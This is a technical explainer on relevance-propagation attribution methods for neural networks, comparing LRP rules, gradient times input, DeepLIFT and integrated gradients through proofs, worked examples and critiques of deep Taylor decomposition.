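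The cancellation works only if the denominator is the full pre-activation, including the bias. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. In the earlier example where h₂ has a bias of +1, LRP-0 and gradient times input both assign 2 and 3 to the inputs. If the denominator at h₂ omits the bias, x₁ and x₂ split its full relevance of 8 in the ratio 2 to 1. Their final scores become 3.33 and 3.67, which sum to the output of 7 but no longer equal gradient times input. Full conservation and the equivalence generally can't both hold in a network with biases.

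The constant ε must also be close to zero, because the losses it causes at each neuron compound along every path through the network. With ε = 0.01, a path through 16 neurons loses about 15% of its relevance if their pre-activations are 1, and about 78% if they are 0.1. So even a small ε can change the relative weight of paths in a deep network.

The backward pass must start from the output neuron's pre-activation. Starting from another value, such as the probability after the softmax, multiplies all the scores by a common factor, which preserves their ranking unless the factor is negative.

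### What LRP-0 inherits from the gradient

A ReLU network computes a single linear function within each linear region, which is a set of inputs that activate the same neurons. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that LRP-0 validly decomposes what the network computes for a given input, because the gradient specifies the linear function that applies there. But LRP-0 contains no information about other regions, so it did not capture how x₂ kept h₁ switched off.

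The equivalence to gradient times input also explains why some LRP-0 heatmaps look clean, since an input of zero always scores zero. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, and added increasing amounts of random noise. The LRP-0 maps were crisp without noise, partly because the background pixels were zero, but deteriorated as noise increased. Maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. They argue from this visual comparison on a small network that LRP-0 implicitly assumes that every part of the input carries signal.

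In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used gradient times input in place of LRP in their experiments because they knew of no LRP software for graphics processors. Given the proofs, their results apply to LRP-0 but not to the alpha-beta rule.

### Curved functions: the ratio f(z)/z

For other non-linear functions, aⱼ/zⱼ and f′(zⱼ) generally differ. Ancona and colleagues proved that, in any network without multiplications between neurons, the epsilon rule's scores equal the input times a modified gradient. This gradient follows the ordinary chain rule except that f(z)/z replaces f′(z) at every non-linear function. The proof is the induction above without the last step, and it assumes that ε is small enough to ignore. This result let them implement the rule with a few lines of code that override the derivative of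 the activation function in TensorFlow, a neural network library.

On a graph of f, f′(z) is the slope of the tangent at z, and f(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to (z, f(z)). The two slopes are equal at every z only if the graph consists of straight lines through the origin, as it does for the ReLU and for variants with a small slope below zero. Shrikumar and colleagues stated their result in 2016 for all piecewise linear functions, which is too broad. For example, a ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at z = 10 its slope is 0 while f(z)/z is 0.6.

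The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) shows the advantage of the ratio. It rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. For a neuron with one input x = 3, a weight of 1 and no bias, the output is tanh(3) = 0.995. The slope there is 0.0099, so gradient times input gives 3 × 0.0099 = 0.030. The ratio is 0.995/3 = 0.332, so LRP gives 3 × 0.332 = 0.995, the whole output. The output would be zero if x were zero, so 0.995 is the better measure of the input's contribution. The 0.030 reflects only how the output responds to small changes around x = 3.

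### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, which the user chooses. For handwritten digits, the 2017 paper uses an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences, its references include the expected frequencies of the four letters. Running the network on the reference input gives every neuron a reference pre-activation z̄ and a reference activation f(z̄).

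Linear layers pass scores back through their weights, as in the ordinary gradient. At a non-linear function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the final scores again equal an input term times a modified gradient:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂ᵍy/∂xᵢ, with g = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

Here x̄ᵢ is the reference value of input i, and ∂ᵍ means that g replaces f′ in the chain rule. When z is close to z̄, the fraction approaches the derivative, so the software can use the derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Biases appear in both z and z̄, so they cancel in the difference. As Koenen and Wright note, they therefore absorb no relevance, and the scores add up exactly to the change in the output.

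The Rescale formula becomes f(z)/z when z̄ and f(z̄) are both zero. This happens throughout the network if the reference input is all zeros, there are no biases, and f(0) = 0. Under these conditions, DeepLIFT and LRP-0 give the same scores.

With a bias, LRP-0 and the Rescale rule can differ considerably. Suppose a neuron computes tanh(x + 1) and x = 2. The pre-activation is 3 and the output is 0.995. LRP-0 divides this output in the ratio 2 to 1, assigning 0.663 to the input and 0.332 to the bias. At x = 0 the neuron would return tanh(1) = 0.762, so the Rescale rule with a reference of zero gives the input 0.995 − 0.762 = 0.233. Gradient times input gives 0.020. Only the Rescale score equals the change in output from setting the input to zero. LRP-0 overstates that change because it divides the output as if it rose in proportion to the pre-activation.

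### Why softplus and sigmoid break the epsilon rule

Softplus, f(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. Between z = −0.01 and z = 0.01, its value rises only from 0.688 to 0.698 and its slope stays close to 0.50, but f(z)/z, the factor that LRP uses, changes from about −69 to about 70.

The cause is that softplus returns ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at z = 0. One can split the ratio into two parts:

f(z)/z = f(0)/z + (f(z) − f(0))/z

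The first part is 0.693/z, which has the same sign as z and grows in magnitude without limit as z approaches zero. It arises because the neuron outputs 0.693 even when its inputs' contributions sum to zero, and LRP still divides this amount among the inputs. The second part is the average slope between 0 and z, which is close to 0.50 here. For functions with f(0) = 0, the first part vanishes and the ratio approaches f′(0) as z approaches zero.

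The problem is worst when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 2.01 and −2.00 to a softplus neuron whose relevance equals its activation. The pre-activation is 0.01, and LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of about 140.3 and −139.6. If the first contribution falls to 1.99, the scores become about −136.9 and 137.6. The scores add up to the neuron's activation in both cases, 0.698 and 0.688, so a conservation check would pass despite the problem.

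The sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, has the same problem because it returns 0.5 at z = 0. The table compares the factors that the three methods use. Its Rescale column assumes a reference pre-activation of zero.

| Function | z | Epsilon rule, f(z)/z | Rescale, (f(z) − f(0))/z | Gradient, f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 3 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.0099 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
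| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softplus | −0.01 | −68.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ancona and colleagues trained convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits, using ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations, and all reached at least 98.6% accuracy. With sigmoid and softplus, the epsilon rule failed, concentrating its scores on a few pixels and producing no meaningful maps. They suggested that the cause was the large ratios of activation output to input near zero, which only ε limits. They did not test this directly, but the arithmetic supports it. The scores in such a network therefore also depend heavily on ε. At z = 0.01, for example, an ε of 0.01 halves the softplus ratio from 70 to 35.

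These results do not contradict the original advice from Bach and colleagues, which covered only functions that map zero to zero.

### GELU and SiLU

Many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the functions GELU and SiLU (also called Swish). *DAVE* (2026), a study of attribution for image transformers, writes both as z · φ(z), where φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution for GELU and the sigmoid for SiLU. The ratio f(z)/z is then φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1, so the problem with softplus does not arise. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) reports that passing relevance unchanged through GELU also works in practice.

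A bounded ratio does not make the epsilon rule equivalent to gradient times input. GELU falls slightly before it rises, and at z = −1 its slope is −0.083 while its ratio is +0.159, so the two methods pass back scores with opposite signs there. Both signs are correct. The slope is negative because a small increase in z would lower the output, and the ratio is positive because increasing z all the way to 0 would raise the output from −0.159 to 0.

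### Removing every subset of features

Sensitivity-n, a property defined by Ancona and colleagues, tests whether an attribution's scores predict what happens when features are removed. For every group of n features, the scores must sum to the drop in the output when the whole group is set to zero. Leave-one-out scores satisfy it for n = 1 by definition. In networks without multiplications between neurons, the Rescale rule with a reference of zero satisfies it when the group contains all the features. The epsilon rule also does so if there are no biases and f(0) = 0.

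Their Proposition 4, mentioned earlier, covers gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out scores, the epsilon rule and the Rescale rule. All five satisfy the property for every n if and only if the model behaves linearly. The "if" direction is simple because, for a linear model, all five give each feature its weight times its value, so removing a group of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores.

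The proof of the other direction follows the argument about min(x₁, x₂). If the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects, one score per feature cannot match all three effects.

The worked network shows that four methods can agree on a score that does not predict the effect of removing that feature, even when the network is linear near the input. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the output is 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 2, because h₂ falls to 1 and h₁ switches off. Setting x₂ to zero also lowers it to 2, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The drops are 3, 3 and 5, and no pair of scores can match all three. With a reference of zero, LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all give x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 3. The score for x₂ matches the drop from removing x₂, and the two scores sum to the drop from removing both, but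 the score for x₁ is 1 less than the drop from removing x₁.

The proof wrongly assumes that every non-linear model has two features whose effects interact. In y = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), for example, the output is non-linear but the two inputs act separately. All the methods except gradient times input then assign tanh(xᵢ) to each input and correctly predict the effect of every removal. Gradient times input fails here, so the proposition still holds for the five methods as a group. But the other four fail because of interactions between features, not because of non-linearity alone.

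### LRP in ordinary gradient software

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, turned the equivalence into a general way of computing LRP. Earlier work had already used the approach, and they supplied a full set of proofs. Linear layers need no change. If Rⱼ = zⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ, the LRP-0 formula reduces to

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ

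There is no fraction left, so there is nothing to stabilise.

At an activation function, the software replaces f(z) with z · [f(z)/z] and treats the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives. The network's output stays the same, but the derivative of this step becomes f(z)/z, as in the result of Ancona and colleagues. Multiplying this derivative by z gives f(z), so the relevance passes through the function unchanged. The bracket is undefined only at z = 0. GELU and SiLU return zero there, so the neuron's relevance is zero and the software can set the step's output to a constant zero.

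Explicit LRP code needs a non-zero ε, which Arras and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary and liable to weaken the explanation. Their version doesn't need one and is faster. For an LRP variant designed for transformers, it took roughly half to two thirds as long as an existing toolbox on the language models BERT and Llama 3.2 1B. Work on the internal components of language models, including *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), now uses the same technique. Scores computed this way correspond to ε = 0, so they can differ noticeably from those of an epsilon rule with a large constant.

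### Why the alpha-beta rule is different

The proofs depend on LRP-0 multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor, which can therefore replace the slope f′(z) of the non-linear function. The alpha-beta rule uses one factor for positive contributions and another for negative ones, so no single number can replace f′(z).

Arras and colleagues show that gradient software can still compute the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, but only if the linear layers are changed too. They replace each pre-activation z with z⁺ · [z/z⁺], where z⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and any positive bias, and the bracket is again treated as a constant. The derivative then passes only through the positive contributions. At the output of the worked network, z is 5 and z⁺ is 6, so the derivative with respect to h₂ changes from 2 to 2 × 5/6 = 1.67, and the one with respect to h₁ changes from −1 to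 0. Both inputs feed h₂ with a weight of 1, so gradient times input gives 1.67 × 2 = 3.33 for x₁ and 1.67 × 1 = 1.67 for x₂, the same scores as before.

This is gradient times input only in a loose sense, because the modified gradient is not the network's gradient. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* describes LRP rules in general as modified gradients, in which the rule's own term replaces the derivative on each connection. This description is enough to compute a rule's scores, but not to tell whether they resemble the real gradient.

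The alpha-1-beta-0 rule agrees with LRP-0 at neurons where no contribution or bias is negative, such as h₂. At other neurons it differs from gradient times input even without any non-linear function. The output layer y = 2h₂ − h₁ is a linear model on its own. At h₂ = 3 and h₁ = 1, all five methods in Proposition 4 assign 6 to h₂ and −1 to h₁, while the alpha-1-beta-0 rule gave them 5 and 0.

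## The Taylor expansion behind the rules and the choice of reference point

The equivalence with gradient times input covers LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, but it doesn't justify the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) derived that rule from Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a chosen point. Their framework, deep Taylor decomposition, also produced the w-squared and box rules, and it became the usual theoretical argument for LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote a review from the same year that calls LRP trustworthy because of its "theoretical underpinning", but they argue that the theory cannot support that trust.

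### Expanding a function around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at x from its value and slopes at another point x̃:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) + remainder

If the reference point x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum account for all of f(x) except the remainder. Each term involves one input, so Montavon and colleagues use it as that input's score.

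A good root removes whatever made the output positive and changes little else. For a photograph of a building, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest that a suitable root would be the same photograph with the building blurred. The two images differ only at the building, so the surrounding trees and sky receive zero relevance.

Montavon and colleagues also wanted non-negative scores that add up to the output. They acknowledged that these two requirements barely constrain the scores. Spreading the output evenly over all the pixels or assigning all of it to the first pixel would meet both.

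The choice of root changes the scores even for a linear function. Near the input (2, 1), the worked network computes y = x₁ + 3x₂. Expanding it around (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3. The nearest root is (1.5, −0.5), and expanding around it gives 0.5 and 4.5. Both pairs add up to the output, 5, and neither expansion has a remainder.

### Why the expansion proceeds layer by layer

Montavon and colleagues had two main objections to expanding a whole deep network at once. The search for the nearest root is slow and may fail. The root also often looks identical to the original image, because tiny changes to the pixels can reduce a deep network's score to zero. The difference between the two images then reveals little about which object produced the score. Samek and colleagues add that a single linear expansion can't describe a function such as x₁x₂ near the origin, where the inputs matter only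 jointly.

A single ReLU neuron is much easier to handle. As *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* points out, it is linear wherever it is active. A first-order expansion there has no remainder, and the roots are the points where the pre-activation reaches zero. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore works one neuron at a time:

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron to its own value.
2. Treat the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron j as a function of the activations in the layer below, and choose a root ã⁽ʲ⁾ where it vanishes.
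3. Send neuron i the message (aᵢ − ãᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) · ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ, with the derivative taken at the root.
4. Add up the messages that each neuron receives, and repeat one layer down.

The second step is difficult below the top layer. A hidden neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, so finding out how it would change means recomputing those layers and the backward pass through them. Montavon and colleagues avoid this with an approximation:

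Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · cⱼ

They treat cⱼ as a constant while the activations below move to the root. The relevance of neuron j is then just a rescaled ReLU. If the search for a root starts at the actual activations and moves in a direction v, the constant cancels and the message becomes

Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖwₖⱼvₖ · Rⱼ

Software can use this formula without ever computing the root. Each direction v gives a different propagation rule.

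### How good the approximation is

For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ, as shown in the previous section, so it is constant within a linear region. For alpha-1-beta-0, cⱼ varies, but Montavon and colleagues argue that it varies only weakly. An activation affects its own factor through one term in a sum over many neurons, so changing that activation should change the factor little. Samek and colleagues make a similar argument for the gamma rule and conclude by induction that the approximation carries over from each layer to the one below.

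The argument relies on the sums having many terms, and it fails in the worked network. At the output, alpha-1-beta-0 gives h₂ all the relevance, so h₂'s relevance equals y. Near the input, y varies as x₁ + 3x₂, and expanding this around (0, 0) gives x₁ a relevance of 2 and x₂ a relevance of 3. The approximation instead fixes c at 5/3, the ratio of h₂'s relevance to its activation. Expanding 5/3 · (x₁ + x₂) then gives 3.33 and 1.67, the alpha-1-beta-0 scores from earlier. The rule ranks x₁ first because the approximation leaves out how h₁ changes along with h₂.

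Montavon and colleagues tested the approximation on a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They replaced the constant with a second model, trained to predict the relevance in the lower layer from the activations. The heatmaps had similar quality, which they took as evidence that the approximation holds. They also found that the scores from the simpler version added up to the output for every image they plotted. Neither result strongly supports the approximation. They compared the heatmaps by eye, and the network had only two layers of ReLUs. The scores would add up even if the approximation were poor, because the rules divide relevance into shares that sum to one.

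### Each rule's reference point

The first hidden neuron in the worked network, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how a rule determines its reference point. At (2, 1) the neuron's value is 1, and suppose its relevance is also 1. Every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root. Expanding around the root (s, s) gives x₁ a score of 2 − s and x₂ a score of s − 1, which add up to 1 for any s.

| Rule | How the inputs move | Reference point | x₁ | x₂ |
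|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Both shrink to zero | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | Both shrink by half | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | x₁ shrinks by two thirds, x₂ by one third | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | Only x₁ shrinks, because its weight is positive | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| W-squared | Both take the shortest path to a root | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As γ increases from zero, the gamma rule's root moves along the line x₁ = x₂ from the LRP-0 root towards the alpha-1-beta-0 root.

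The epsilon rule's reference point isn't a true root, because the neuron still has a value of 0.5 there, which is the half of the relevance that the rule loses. Samek and colleagues give the reference point as the actual input multiplied by ε/(h + ε), so a larger ε moves it closer to the input and leaves less of the output to explain.

The score of the second input, x₂, depends on the reference point, and each score is correct for its own comparison. Compared with (0, 0), x₂ is higher, which lowers h, so it scores −1. Compared with (1, 1), it hasn't changed and scores 0. Compared with (1.5, 1.5), it is lower, which raises h, so it scores 0.5. A positive score for x₂ therefore doesn't mean that increasing x₂ would increase h.

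The reference point also differs between neurons. Under alpha-1-beta-0, h₁ has its root at (1, 1), while h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has its root at (0, 0). Integrated gradients uses a single reference input for the whole explanation, but such an LRP map has none, so a user has no comparison image to display.

Higgs and colleagues compared the rules in a trained network with three hidden layers that predicted the state of the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic set of three equations. They used the epsilon rule in every layer, or replaced it only in the penultimate layer with gamma or alpha-1-beta-0. The epsilon and gamma versions each had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while the alpha-1-beta-0 version had a correlation of 0.68.

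### What restricts the choice of root

Montavon and colleagues chose roots according to the range of values a layer can receive. They recommended alpha-1-beta-0 after ReLUs because both the activations there and the rule's root are never negative, and they likewise matched the input-layer rules to the range of the data. Sixt and Landgraf object that the range doesn't single out one root. For the neuron h, any root (s, s) with s ≥ 0 is possible after a ReLU, so x₂ could still get any score of −1 or more.

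Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the output would be zero when all the inputs are zero. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that a neuron with a negative bias is inactive at the origin. Its slope there is zero, so an expansion around the origin would give every input a score of zero.

Positive biases can push a root outside the range of possible activations. If h had a bias of +1, the gamma rule with γ = 1 would have its root at (−0.67, 0.33), which is impossible because ReLU activations can't be negative. Large image networks have positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues let these biases absorb relevance, as Bach and colleagues had.

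Samek and colleagues list no derivation from a Taylor expansion for the flat rule, or for the alpha-beta rule except when α = 1 and β = 0. The theory therefore did not cover the setting α = 2 and β = 1, which LRP's developers had recommended.

### Sixt and Landgraf's four arguments

**Roots must lie in the input's linear region.** A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within the linear region that contains the input. Outside it, the slopes may be completely different and the error has no bound. Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer doesn't relax this condition. The root for a layer's activations must lie in the same linear region as those activations, with regions defined by the part of the network above them. These regions can be tiny, since their number can grow exponentially with depth, and the propagation rules have no step that keeps the root inside.

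**Fixed roots lead back to the gradient.** Suppose that the roots stay where they are when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the scores are then

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ

Montavon and colleagues expanded the network layer by layer because they wanted a more stable method than a single Taylor expansion of the whole network. With fixed roots, however, both methods give the same result, which is gradient times input when the root is zero.

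The formula assumes that all neurons in a layer share one root, but deep Taylor decomposition allows each neuron its own. If these separate roots are fixed, each path keeps its true derivative but has its own reference point. In the worked network, the output has derivatives of −1 and 2 with respect to h₁ and h₂. Using the roots (1, 1) for h₁ and (0, 0) for h₂ gives x₁ a score of −1 × (2 − 1) + 2 × (2 − 0) = 3, and x₂ a score of 1 × (1 − 1) + 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. The composite that used LRP-0 at the output and alpha-1-beta-0 below gave the same scores. With fixed roots, the scores therefore depend less strictly on the gradient than the formula suggests, but the user still has to choose the reference points.

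Choosing a root that depends on the activations can justify any explanation. The next expansion must then differentiate the root too, so the scores depend on the root's derivative with respect to the activations. The theory restricts where the root may lie but doesn't restrict this derivative.

The two answers for h₂ in the worked network illustrate the problem. Alpha-1-beta-0 lowers h₂ until 2h₂ = h₁, which puts the root at h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5. If the root stays there as the input changes, the relevance of h₂ is 2h₂ − 1, and expanding this along the line from the input to the origin assigns the inputs 3.33 and 1.67. If the root follows h₁, the relevance is 2h₂ − h₁, and the same procedure assigns them 2 and 3. The ranking of the inputs reverses even though the root and the relevance of h₂ are the same in both cases at the actual input. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could obtain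 any explanation by choosing how the root moves.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as softplus doesn't solve the problem. The network would have no separate linear regions, so a root could lie anywhere, but a first-order expansion would leave a remainder, and good accuracy might require many higher-order terms. Each layer's expansion also differentiates the derivative from the layer above. In a ReLU network these second derivatives are zero within a linear region, but with softplus they are not, and a network of n layers involves derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say that nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

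They also contrast the theory with Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result that singles out one root or rule.

### Where the roots fell in a small network

Sixt and Landgraf checked the first argument by computing the roots explicitly. They used an untrained network with three layers of ten ReLU neurons each. Its weights were random, and its biases were zero or negative, as the theory required. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1. To confirm that their code computed the right rules, they compared its scores with those from the Captum library. The two sets of scores differed by less than 10⁻⁸.

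The gradient at each root was compared with the gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, so a difference proves that the root lies outside the input's region. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.70% of the roots. This is an upper limit on the share of valid roots, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. The LRP-0, w-squared and alpha-1-beta-0 rules also had roots outside the region.

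In 13.85% of cases under the gamma rule, the network's output at the root was exactly the same as at the original input, so there was no difference in output for the expansion to explain.

The experiment shows that the rules don't always pick valid roots. Sixt and Landgraf needed only a counterexample, so they used an untrained network, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the rules fail in trained ones. They expect the rules to do worse in deeper networks, which have more regions. That seems likely, although training could change the size of the regions around realistic inputs.

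Part of the derivation holds even with misplaced roots. Each neuron's own pre-activation is a linear function, so its expansion is exact however far away the root is. The error comes from treating cⱼ as constant, since this factor summarises the layers above, where neurons may switch on or off between the input and the root. The reference points in the table therefore correctly describe what each rule does at one neuron, but the theory doesn't establish that combining thousands of these steps gives a correct account of the network.

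### Judging roots by their explanations

Samek and colleagues wrote their chapter before this critique, but it contains the main reply to it. They note that the field has no accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, and they don't try to supply one. In their view, the Taylor framework helps researchers design rules, and researchers can choose between those rules by measuring the quality of the explanations.

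They also recommend choosing a reference point close to the actual data, because this puts the explanation in a better context. For LRP-0, this point is the origin, which is far from most inputs, and they blame this distance for the irrelevant detail in its heatmaps. They attribute the cleaner results of the epsilon and gamma rules to closer reference points.

We can't choose between the rules by how close their reference points are to the input, although closeness is a reasonable aim. In the table, the w-squared root is closest to (2, 1), at a distance of 0.71, compared with 1 for alpha-1-beta-0 and 2.24 for LRP-0. Yet Samek and colleagues recommend gamma or alpha-1-beta-0 after a ReLU, not w-squared. With the epsilon rule, the user can bring the reference point as close as they like, but only by explaining less of the output. For whole networks, Montavon and colleagues rejected the nearest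 root because it was too close to the image to be informative.

Conservation doesn't decide either, since every root of h gives scores that add up to 1.

Tests are still a legitimate basis for using a rule, since a procedure can work well without a sound derivation. Sixt and Landgraf's proofs don't show that any particular heatmap is wrong. But if users choose a rule because it did well in tests, the evidence for it covers only networks and tasks like those tested. The Taylor derivation adds no independent reason for confidence, because it could have accommodated a different rule just as easily.

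### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the network backward* (2026) proposes a foundation that needs no root points. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a two-player game in which the players move backwards through its neurons. The 2026 paper uses two such games, in which a path starts at the output, moves back one layer at a time, and stops if it reaches an inactive neuron. The turn passes to the opponent when the path follows a negative weight and stays with the same player when the weight is positive.

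In the first game, the size of each weight determines how likely the path is to follow that connection and how much the path counts. The paper proves that the gradient for an input is the total weight of the paths that reach that input on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

The second game reproduces the alpha-beta rule for all values of α and β, including those that deep Taylor decomposition could not derive. At each neuron, the path can continue through the positive contributions, with weight α, or through the negative ones, with weight β. The player then chooses a neuron within that group. The payoffs are logarithms of the contributions, plus a bonus for choosing unpredictably. At the standard size of this bonus, the best strategy is to choose each neuron with probability proportional to its contribution, which is how the alpha-beta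 rule divides relevance. The small constant that stabilises the rule becomes an option to leave the game.

With α = 2 and β = 1, two paths in the worked network lead to x₁. The path through h₂ has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2/3 = 2.67. The path through h₁ has a weight of 1 × 2 = 2, but it counts negatively because h₁ lowers the output. The difference is 0.67, and multiplying it by the output of 5 gives 3.33, the same score as before.

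This account involves no Taylor expansion, so the objection about linear regions doesn't apply to it. In this account, the scores are differences between weighted sets of paths. The theorem holds exactly for ReLU networks, but in transformers it holds only if one keeps the attention pattern, the normalisation statistics and the slopes of the GELU functions fixed.

However, an exact description of a rule doesn't justify using it. The game gives x₂ a score of 11.67 in the same example, so the total is again 15 for an output of 5. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one value of α over another, or the second game over the first. The paper acknowledges that its results are "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" and that a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to use. The user still has a free choice, but of the game instead of the root point.

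The game suggests new variants of the rule. Reducing the bonus for unpredictability, for instance, concentrates the paths on the largest contributions. The paper tuned this and other settings on an image transformer and tested the result on 565 images. The tuned version scored 0.711 for how well the relevance matched human outlines of the labelled object, compared with 0.644 for the best competing method, a version of the gamma rule, and 0.509 for the exact alpha-beta rule. But existing LRP rules did better than the tuned version when the test was how far the model's output fell after the highest-scoring pixels were removed. The paper warns that sharper maps can leave out evidence that the network uses elsewhere in the picture.

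## Simple non-linear functions on which a fixed reference fails

The theory doesn't determine which rule to use, but functions of one or two inputs can reveal a rule's mistakes because it is easy to work out what they compute. Critics of LRP have relied on a few such functions since 2016. Because these functions contain biases, unlike the worked network, LRP-0 and gradient times input give different results from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT here refers to its Rescale rule, which uses the average slope of each non-linear function between the reference and the actual input. The reference is zero in the first examples.

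### Saturation

Suppose that either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used this function in their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT. At (1, 1) the hidden neuron has a pre-activation of −1, so it is inactive, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias. LRP-0 therefore assigns a relevance of 1 to the bias and 0 to each input. Gradient times input also assigns 0 to each input, because the function is flat there. But the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0, so the inputs together account for the whole output.

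DeepLIFT and integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hidden neuron's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 while its activation falls from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT uses an average slope of one half. For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half.

Switching to the epsilon, gamma or alpha-1-beta-0 rule doesn't help, because these rules also give an inactive neuron no relevance. Leave-one-out scores are zero too, because either input alone keeps the output at 1. Zero is a reasonable score for the effect of removing one input, but a poor one for a method meant to divide the output among the inputs.

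Sundararajan and colleagues used the one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, to argue that gradients violate an axiom they call sensitivity. The axiom requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and give different outputs. They wrote that DeepLIFT and LRP both address this problem by using a reference. This is true of DeepLIFT, which gives x a score of 1, but LRP-0 gives x a score of 0, for the same reason as before.

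### A threshold

The second example from Shrikumar and colleagues is a single neuron with a large negative bias:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

At x = 11 the output is 1. The input contributes 11 to the pre-activation and the bias contributes −10, so LRP-0 gives x a score of 11 and the bias −10. Setting x to zero would lower the output by only 1.

The score of x also jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 as x passes 10 and the neuron turns on, even though the output is still close to 0.

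| Method | Score at x = 9 | At x = 10.01 | At x = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, gradient times input | 0 | 10.01 | 11 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.89 |
| LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The epsilon rule only turns the jump into a steep ramp. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule removes the jump, because x makes the only positive contribution and so receives relevance equal to the output.

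In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) proved that this difference extends to networks of ReLUs and max-pooling. LRP-0 can jump when an input crosses the point where a ReLU switches on, while alpha-1-beta-0 changes continuously there. Every rule can jump when a different activation becomes the largest in a max-pooling group. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%, so the jumps do occur in a large trained network. The steadier maps are not necessarily more accurate, since alpha-1-beta-0 is steadier because it discards negative contributions.

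Leaving the bias out of the denominator works in the threshold example only because the bias there is negative. For ReLU(x + 10) at x = 1, the output is 11, and setting x to zero lowers it by 1. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator correctly gives x a score of 1. Without the bias in the denominator, both LRP-0 and alpha-1-beta-0 give x all 11. Some researchers do leave the bias out. For example, *EventRPG* (2024), a study of data from event cameras, uses the alpha-beta rule without the bias term so that conservation holds.

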